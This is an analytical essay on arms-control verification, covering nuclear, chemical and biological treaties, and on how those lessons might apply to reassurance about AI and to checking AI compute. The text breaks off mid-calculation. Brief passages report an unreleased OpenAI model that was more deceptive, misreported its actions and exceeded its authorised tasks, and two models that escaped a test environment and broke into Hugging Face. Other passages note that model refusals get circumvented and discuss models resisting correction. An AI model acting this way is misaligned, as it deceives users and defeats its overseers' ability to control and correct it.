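The researchers' results table lists 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. These ratings call for some caution because the same researchers classified the technologies and judged whether each outcome fitted the theory. Some predictions are also hard to get wrong. For example, successful nuclear inspections and a failed 1964 proposal to freeze missiles both count as strong support for the same hypothesis. Motor vehicles also count as strong support, although the table records no attempt to limit them.

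Cases in which a technology changed over time are more convincing evidence. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

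Satellites became harder to inspect over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, does not provide for inspections of satellites, because American officials thought they could spot a violation themselves. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces relied on satellites for much of their ordinary work. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspectors would see could "create an unacceptable risk".

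Improvements in spy satellites could also explain the missile case. Vaynman used the same negotiations to illustrate better monitoring in an earlier article with Andrew Coe. She and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate stressed physical differences between the rockets, not better photographs. Both changes probably helped, but one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

### How much monitoring a deal can survive

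*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring strong enough to catch cheating may also show a rival how to win a war. The paper uses this to explain why states don't let inspectors go anywhere at any time, even though doing so could in principle address a rival's fear of cheating and save both sides the cost of an arms race.

In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. A deal saves money and perhaps a war, and the watching state can offer part of the saving as a reward for compliance. Let S be the largest reward it can offer, and G what the weapon would be worth to the other state, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. Let k be the cost of trying to build the weapon in a given period, q the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and d the chance of detecting an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Leaving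 out the discount that the model applies to later payoffs, the state has no reason to cheat if

[q + d(1 − q)]S ≥ qG − k

The left side is the reward a state can expect to lose by cheating, either because it finishes the weapon and everyone sees it, or because the other state catches it first. The right side is what it can expect to gain by cheating.

Suppose, with made-up values, that a state gains 10 from an agreement and would gain 50 from building a banned weapon, but loses 1 by trying. If it fails to finish the weapon, it keeps the 10 unless inspectors detect the attempt. If it has a 10 per cent chance of finishing before anyone can stop it, inspectors need at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting an unfinished attempt to deter it. If the state could build the weapon faster, so that its chance of finishing was 20 per cent, they would need at least an 87.5 per cent chance of detection.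 Technologies that can quickly produce a decisive weapon therefore need much closer monitoring.

This is the minimum level of monitoring that will work. There is also a maximum, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If spies and satellites alone reach the minimum, the deal needs no inspectors. Otherwise it survives only if the minimum is below the maximum. With a maximum of 50 per cent, a deal is possible for the slow weapon in the example but not for the fast one.

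On this theory, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon was. The obstacle is therefore everything else inspectors would see, since inspections could overcome distrust alone. When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, inspections must be more intrusive to reach the minimum, while integration makes each inspection more dangerous to allow.

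The difficulty of inspection also depends on what an agreement bans. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on building it into weapons. Plants that produce the material are usually large and few, but weapons work is small, quick and easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspectors looking for weapons work might need access to many military bases, where a government keeps other secrets.

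Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had given up its weapons. "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" explains this as a trade-off between proving compliance and protecting security. On this account, Iraq believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. That fear had some basis, since American officials admitted in 1999 that American spies had worked under cover on UN inspection teams. But Saddam also wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he still had weapons, so the trade-off probably explains only part of his behaviour.

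The arms races in the study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the trade-off is important, though it doesn't show that the trade-off caused all that spending. The trade-off is also a convenient excuse, because a government hiding a banned weapon may give the same reason for refusing an inspection as one protecting legitimate secrets.

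Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed highly intrusive inspections but ended them after a fixed period, partly to limit what each side could learn about the other's bases. A defeated country doesn't get such protection. After the First World War, Germany had little choice about admitting Allied inspectors, who had to work out which machines in its factories were meant for weapons. The firm Rheinmetall managed to make artillery under the cover of railway work.

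### Chemicals: a purpose that inspectors can test

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for something the treaty permits, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The criterion covers chemicals that nobody had invented when negotiations ended in 1992, so a government can't escape the ban by altering a molecule.

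A ban on intentions alone would be very hard to enforce, so the definition permits a chemical only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A waterworks can hold many tonnes of chlorine because it needs that much to treat water. If a company buys 200 tonnes of an ingredient to make ink, but its ink sales account for only 40 tonnes, inspectors can ask about the other 160 without judging the owner's character. An owner with peaceful plans would still fail the test by holding far more than those plans require.

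The test works less well where the permitted purpose is vague. The convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a sedating gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hostages, and well over 100 hostages died. Members argued for years about whether the exception covered such chemicals. In 2021 a majority decided, over Russia's objections, that it did not cover their use as an aerosol.

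For routine inspections, the convention sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and commercial use. Those on the first list have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Members declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts, and many ordinary chemical plants that could switch to making them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check that each plant's work matches its declaration and look for signs of first-list chemicals.

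The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections in 2019, when several thousand plants were eligible. If inspectors chose 160 of 4,000 ordinary plants at random each year, any one plant would have a 4 per cent chance of a visit in a given year and about a 34 per cent chance of at least one visit over ten years. That may deter a company with a lot to lose, but a government prepared to take risks might accept those odds.

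Chemicals look hard to inspect on Vaynman and Volpe's two measures, because chemical plants are hard to tell apart by purpose and nearly every industry uses their products. But armed forces kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspecting those units revealed little about the rest of the military. Chemical companies also had less to fear from inspection than the wide use of chemicals suggests, because their processes were old enough to contain few valuable secrets, and in many countries they were already used to government inspectors.

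Industry helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which include "managed access". This lets a host lock documents in a safe or cover sensitive equipment while inspectors work. The American law that carries out the convention goes further. It lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

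### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. If a member suspects a secret one, it can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. On paper this is much stronger than the IAEA's special inspection, but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

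Some technologies are harder to inspect partly because the host has time to remove the evidence. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 more hours to let the team into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time, but a host with five days could still clean a small laboratory quite thoroughly.

An inspection that found nothing would also embarrass the accuser. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site is making chemical weapons, and thinks that inspectors would have only a 50 per cent chance of finding proof if it were. If they found nothing, the government should still be about 67 per cent sure. But the accused state would announce that inspectors had cleared it, and many people would believe this. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew about the site, and could expect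 a challenge inspection of its own sites in return.

In 2018, someone used a nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia, whose declared chemical weapons the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had certified as destroyed six months earlier. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical, which laboratories could do from samples taken in Salisbury, but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

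The power to request inspections may still be useful even if nobody has used it, because a government considering a secret plant has to allow for an inspection. But that possibility becomes less worrying each year that nobody requests one.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack that had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. Inspectors could confirm that those chemicals were gone, but they soon doubted that Syria had declared everything. By late 2024 they had raised 26 problems with its account and settled only seven.

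According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, the OPCW concluded in 2023 that it could not consider Syria's chemical weapons declaration accurate and complete. Members had already taken away Syria's vote in 2021, after the organisation found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine against civilians. Inspectors had established that the government was breaking the treaty, but could not say what it still had or where.

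Syria's government was fighting a civil war, so, like Iraq's, it would have had reasons to keep foreigners away from its bases even if it had given up all its chemical weapons. The difference between the two cases became clear only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities promised to cooperate.

In May 2026 inspectors, with the new government's help, found a large quantity of chemical weapons that Syria had never declared. In June the government added one production site, two storage sites and munitions to Syria's declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the hidden aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) described this as the first such destruction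 in Syria since 2014.

In early November, inspectors found what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition. The government says it has also arranged interviews with witnesses and handed over more than 100,000 documents, though another minister said 100,000 pages. The foreign minister warned in October that landmines, damaged sites and missing records were slowing the work, and that nobody yet knew the full extent of the programme.

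Syria's new leaders have much less to lose from disclosure, because they can blame everything on Assad, whom they overthrew. Syria regained its rights in the OPCW in July. In return for disclosure, its leaders also want an agreed timetable for finishing the inspections and lifting the remaining special measures against the country, which Syria called for at a meeting in The Hague in November, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. A deadline would help inspectors if it made officials answer faster, but it could hurt if it ended the search while hidden sites remained.

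Inspectors suddenly found much more after Assad's fall, but chemistry and the treaty's rules were much the same as before, so neither explains the increase. Vaynman and Volpe set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology. In the 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman turns to politics and argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible.

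### Biology: the same test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also permits only types and quantities of biological agents that fit a peaceful purpose. Quantity is much weaker evidence here, because a laboratory with a small, legal sample could grow a large stock later. A researcher developing a vaccine may also need the same dangerous microbe as someone developing a weapon.

No one is responsible for applying the test. The convention has only a small support office in Geneva. Members are supposed to submit information about their laboratories each year, but many don't.

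The Biological Weapons Convention fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory badly. Biotechnology since the 1950s falls in their "dead zone", where they expect almost no agreements, yet most of the world has joined the convention. They attribute this partly to a mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. They still rate the case as moderate support for their theory because governments could agree on a ban but not on how to verify it.

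The comparison with chemicals exposes a weakness in the theory. Biology and chemicals both have low military integration and high civilian integration, so the theory could predict either outcome. Vaynman and Volpe looked at the negotiations to decide which kind of integration mattered more. They found that chemical companies' concerns were manageable, while companies working in biology had valuable new discoveries to protect and fought hard against inspections. Their account is believable, but nobody could have derived it from the two properties alone.

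### The failed protocol of 2001

In the early 1990s government experts examined 21 ways of verifying the ban on biological weapons and concluded that none would be enough alone but that some combinations might help. Negotiations on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and could have investigated suspected violations.

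The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 and said further changes would not fix it. American officials argued that the visits would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat, since a weapons programme could use a small undeclared building with ordinary equipment. They also said that inspectors would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk, and that the protocol could weaken export controls. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought the draft fell below the minimum level of monitoring needed to detect cheating and also exceeded the maximum that would keep sensitive information safe.

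That September, *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same. The plant made only harmless microbes, and officials called the work defensive. The project gave the American argument some support by showing how easily such a plant could escape notice. But it also gave other countries a reason to want visits to American laboratories, because a foreign inspector who found the plant might not have believed the explanation.

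Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union's members, argued that it might discourage some governments from cheating even if it didn't catch every violation, because a cheat would have to lie in a formal declaration and then worry about visits. A 20 per cent chance of detection, for example, would deter a government that stood to lose more than four times what it could gain. Britain had held practice inspections at its own sites and thought that managed access could protect commercial secrets. Iran and several other countries also hoped the protocol would loosen Western controls on exports of biotechnology.

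The two sides also disagreed about the danger of a clean result. If visits exposed only one cheat in ten, a clean visit should lower a 10 per cent suspicion of cheating only to 9.1 per cent. American officials feared that governments would treat a clean visit as proof of innocence. That risk was real, but governments could have guarded against it by saying plainly how little a visit could establish. The Americans had a strong case that the draft was poor at detecting cheating, but a weaker one for abandoning the negotiations, because they had no comparable system to offer instead.

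In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, members settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects. Vaynman and Volpe date the protocol's failure to that year.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors of its own, so accusations go to political bodies. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were working on biological weapons. Ukraine and the United States said the laboratories did public health research. The treaty's members held a special meeting but could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. Russia produced no convincing evidence, and most governments had good reasons to disbelieve it, but no standing inspectorate could visit the laboratories and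 publish its findings.

Members returned to the subject in December 2022 and set up a working group whose topics include compliance and verification. They hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but that autumn they were still divided over whether any new measures should be legally binding. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work. The treaty still had no inspectorate in 2026. Its next review conference is due by the end of 2027, where members by custom decide by consensus, so a single government could block a new protocol.

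## Can the stated aims of AI developers and governments be relied on?

Iran denies wanting a nuclear weapon, but several American AI companies openly say they are trying to build the systems their country's rivals fear. According to Patell and Guest, OpenAI and the heads of Anthropic and Meta are among those who have said they want systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. This goal is public, so the dispute is over what the companies, or the American government, would do with such a system.

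### A purpose that users choose

Training a general AI model on a vast range of text and tasks gives it many abilities at once. A company that wants a better programming assistant will probably also get a model that is better at finding security flaws. The same model can help a student with an essay and a military planner with a target list. Even a truthful developer can therefore describe only the uses it expects or allows, and its customers will find others.

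Leaving out the dangerous abilities is also hard. A country that does not want weapons-grade uranium can stop enriching at 5 per cent, but Patell and Guest warn that AI abilities that threaten other countries may appear as a by-product of general progress. A developer would then have to find and suppress them, which is harder than choosing not to add them.

Foreign governments have to consider the US government's aims as well as the companies', so a company could keep every promise it makes about its products and still not reassure the Chinese government. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. Years earlier, when Google's DeepMind built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power.

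### Promises made before a large gain in power

In "Demonstrating Restraint", Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They worry that a frightened rival might start a war to stop the United States from getting far enough ahead to do this. The extreme case is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its owner could get its way indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make such a lead possible, partly because the leader would have to escape serious nuclear retaliation, but a rival might go to war just because it fears one.

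The power shift problem, an obstacle to reassurance familiar from nuclear programmes, is that a country's present conduct may not predict how it will behave once others can no longer punish it. With AI, penalties could also lose their force. Forfeiting $100 billion would hurt now, but it might be trivial for a country whose economy had grown many times larger through AI.

The aims of developers and governments may change (the type shift problem). Dominance may become more tempting as it becomes more achievable, and there is no record of how officials behave with power on this scale because none has ever held it.

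An appendix to the paper turns this into a condition. Let c be what a preventive war would cost the rival, V what it would lose if the United States trampled it, and p the chance that a restrained United States later turns aggressive. Waiting costs the rival pV on average and fighting costs it c, so it should wait only if

p ≤ c/V

If being trampled would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival should tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance of being trampled. If a government's peaceful aims have a 2 per cent chance of changing each year, the illustrative rate used earlier, the cumulative chance of change would pass 10 per cent during the sixth year, and even a perfectly convincing promise would no longer be enough.

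Patell and Guest are more hopeful than this suggests, because a real rival would be unsure about much else. It might see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get one if it is, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it for trampling. Multiplied together, these give an 8 per cent chance of trampling, which is below the 10 per cent threshold, so the United States would not have to do anything more. If the rival were certain of the first two, its estimate would be 40 per cent, and the United States would have to bring that down to 10. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would have to last only until then.

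This kind of uncertainty is not very comfortable to rely on. If AI keeps improving, rivals may become more confident that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States is about to gain it. They would then need the most reassurance when an American promise was hardest to believe.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

Patell and Guest consider the four kinds of costly signal that Quek tested.

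| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would embarrass its leaders if they broke it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Assets held by a third party |

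Sunk costs are a very poor signal of restraint in this setting. In an invented example, a preventive war would do 10 units of damage to the United States, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 10 on reassurance to avoid the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then gain the 50. It could therefore match anything the restrained government spent. Instalment costs have the same defect.

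Unlike scrapping missiles, spending money on reassurance takes away nothing that an aggressive government would need if it expects to have overwhelming AI later.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the penalty depends on what the government does. In the example, the penalty for trampling would have to be at least 50. Both kinds of government might accept that penalty, so the rival would not learn which kind it faced, but neither kind would have a reason to break the promise.

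A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it, and a country that powerful could ignore foreign disapproval. Patell and Guest therefore find reducible costs more promising, because they take away something material and don't depend on anyone's anger. But governments have hardly ever used them to show restraint.

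The model is deliberately harsh in assuming that the United States is certain to get its decisive advantage, so it does not show that costly signals are useless to a rival with ordinary doubts.

### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee is an act that would leave the United States unable to trample its rivals even if it wanted to. It would avoid both the power shift and type shift problems, because a later president's wishes would no longer matter. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems lacked dangerous abilities, or would refuse to use them even when their operators asked.

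At present nobody can give such a guarantee. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also remove the refusals cheaply, so checking a model once would not be enough. A rival would have to verify that the systems it knew about were as described and that there were no others. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem of verifying correctness and completeness.

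Two further obstacles have no close nuclear equivalent. A model that never helped with an attack could still help invent a new material or engine, which the armed forces could then use in a weapon. A guarantee that covered this would have to restrict a great deal of useful research. A restrained model could also help engineers build an unrestrained successor. In principle, each model could refuse to help unless its successor carried the same guarantee, but then people might be unable to correct a mistake in the guarantee or remove a bad principle that someone had deliberately put there.

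### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest think the United States could soon start on some measures, mostly changes to institutions. It could keep up regular diplomacy and appoint officials with a record of restraint. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how a model should behave. The government could require an audit whenever someone removed such a safeguard. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and covert action, which the law now lets a president keep from most members for long periods.

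Congress could also insist on being consulted before the United States uses force. A 2014 bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. That wording might miss an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

Patell and Guest expect that none of these measures will be enough alone, but hope that several together might be. That seems plausible if the rival is only mildly worried. But a later government could reverse most of the measures, and some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

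Their speculative measures would be harder to reverse. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked someone. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Making them detect attacks reliably would be hard because both sides would have reasons to fool them. A simpler version would disable itself inside a rival's airspace, so it would only need to determine its own location.

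Under the last idea, automatic degradation, a first strike by the United States would automatically damage its own assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres. The 2015 Iran agreement had a loosely similar "snapback" clause. If one party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these today, and they are not sure that it should. A false alarm could be disastrous, and an aggressive United States might take its chips back by force. They answer the objection that reassurance is a concession to adversaries by pointing out that the United States would benefit from avoiding a war. That is a fair point, but a government that agreed might still prefer a less burdensome way to avoid one.

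### Anthropic's pause pledge

AI companies' recent conduct gives some idea of how they treat their own promises. Those promises are about safety, so this conduct is only indirect evidence on whether AI would be used to attack other countries, which is what worries foreign governments.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability. The original text said this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

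Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for replacing the pledge. First, it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals, on which it grades its own progress, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

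Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic feared less responsible developers would take the lead if it paused and they did not. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The pledge was weaker than many people had thought. Since the second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause. They came to see the change fairly favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, and because Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place. They still object that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work. The blogger thezvi is harsher,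 arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification adds no commitment. A more substantial revision that month allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

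This looks a little like a type shift, although Anthropic says that its circumstances changed, not its aims. The difference would matter little to someone who had relied on the pledge, which lasted 29 months. Anthropic blamed the possibility that rivals might not match its restraint, and that problem will affect any promise a company makes alone. But Anthropic announced the change publicly, before its models reached the higher levels of ability, so the episode is not evidence that it would break a rule in secret.

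### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

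The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that it was less likely to give up on hard tasks. OpenAI had also paused the training of some of its most capable models while it strengthened safeguards. The company gave something up by making these decisions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called the cancelled launch a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

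OpenAI's loss from shelving the model was limited, though. It had introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It was also under heavy scrutiny, because two of its models had escaped their test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A model that misreports its work is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. If 95 per cent of careful companies and 60 per cent of careless ones would have done the same, an observer who was 50 per cent confident that OpenAI is careful before the decision should be only about 61 per cent confident after it.

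The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned launch because of its own test results, at least while people were watching. The company might choose differently if a rival were about to overtake it, or if the model were worth far more.

A foreign government might not be at all reassured when a company cancels a model's release, because the company can still keep the model and use it internally. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A rival that fears what the United States could do with advanced AI has little reason to worry less just because the public cannot buy it.

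### The White House accord

The day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

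The companies said they signed the accord to build trust with customers and the public. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The signatures alone are very weak evidence of intent, but some of the commitments are specific enough to check. Outsiders can find out whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no single testing method and names no common auditor. Two companies could therefore both pass after very different examinations, which will make their results harder to compare.

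Trump also signed the accord, but all four of its commitments apply to the companies. It contains no promise about what the American government will do with their models.

### Repairing or exploiting a flaw

Under the accord, companies are to ensure that their models do not hack technical systems "in unintended ways". That wording does not cover intentional hacking, such as a government agency using a model to break into a foreign network.

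Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed equipment that could make some promises about AI much easier to check. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could read everything going in and out. For example, that processor could certify to rivals that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount.

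But they acknowledge that even equipment that worked perfectly could not always show whether someone was misusing AI, because that often depends on what the person does with the result after it has left the chip. For example, a hospital's security staff and a foreign intelligence service might search the same software for vulnerabilities and get the same list. The hardware could not establish which of them meant to repair the flaws and which meant to exploit them.

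The hardware can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses only where their computations differ. Petrie and colleagues hope that researchers will learn to identify more such differences. They also suggest getting context from inspections, whistleblowers, financial records and intelligence. For instance, investigators could ask whether a person searching for flaws in software was responsible for that software, and whether they told its maker about the flaws.

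The answers would help, but an agency could report nine flaws and keep the tenth secret. Someone could also search for a flaw in order to repair it, then decide a week later to sell it, and the chip's record of the search would be the same.

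## How could inspectors check what AI computers are used for?

Most proposals for checking AI computers begin with a declaration, as nuclear inspections do. The owner of a large group of AI chips tells inspectors how many it has and what they have been running, and the inspectors check this account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts its version from an IAEA framework. Its version covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, because checking smaller computers would be more intrusive and need more precise methods.

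### Three questions about a declaration

| Question | Term | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Correctness | A company trains a new model but reports that it was serving customers |
| Does the declared work obey the rules? | Compliance | A company openly reports training a model on prohibited biological data |
| Is any large-scale computing undeclared? | Completeness | A known data centre runs an unreported job, or a government hides a whole data centre |

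Correctness and completeness mean the same here as in nuclear inspections. Compliance is a separate question because a state can honestly declare something the agreement forbids, as Iran did when it declared uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

Inspectors have to test the models, data and code to judge compliance. An agreement might require a developer, before offering a new model to millions of users, to measure how much the model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Inspectors would want to run that test on the real model, but its owner would not want to hand over the weights, because anyone who copied them would have the model.

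Confidential computing, a security feature on some recent AI chips, may help inspectors check what the chips are used for. The owner and the inspectors each load encrypted material, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved and releases only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

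The inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024) make this point in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and add that the science of testing models is still young. Even with perfect security, inspectors might have no good test for many of the properties they care about.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the three checks. If inspectors would expose 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful cheat would build a hidden data centre and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

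### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track the chips and rely less on searching for secret buildings. Several data centres can increasingly train one model together, so a single building may not look important. Chips also come from only a few suppliers. Inspectors would start with the owner's list or the factory's records, visit each site, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments gave inspectors access.

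Future chips might report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers around the world, signing each answer with a secret digital key. The time each answer took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could answer in the chip's place from somewhere else.

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because few companies are involved in making them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Existing chips are scattered. The research organisation Epoch AI used public sources to identify the sites that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 78 per cent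 of the chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with its own intelligence could probably find more.

Satellites can help find the rest because data centres need a lot of visible cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, the power that roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. They therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement. The eight proposals they compared focused more on sites inspectors would already know about.

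*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that electricity records can reveal a large group of chips and that infrared images can show its heat. But inspectors cannot tell from a power bill alone whether the chips are training AI or running something else, such as a climate simulation. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks.

### Accounting for the chips' time

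Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can use a method called compute accounting. They estimate how much computing the site could have done, subtract the work they have confirmed, and check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their full speed, a figure known as utilisation. There are 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days, so the data centre produces

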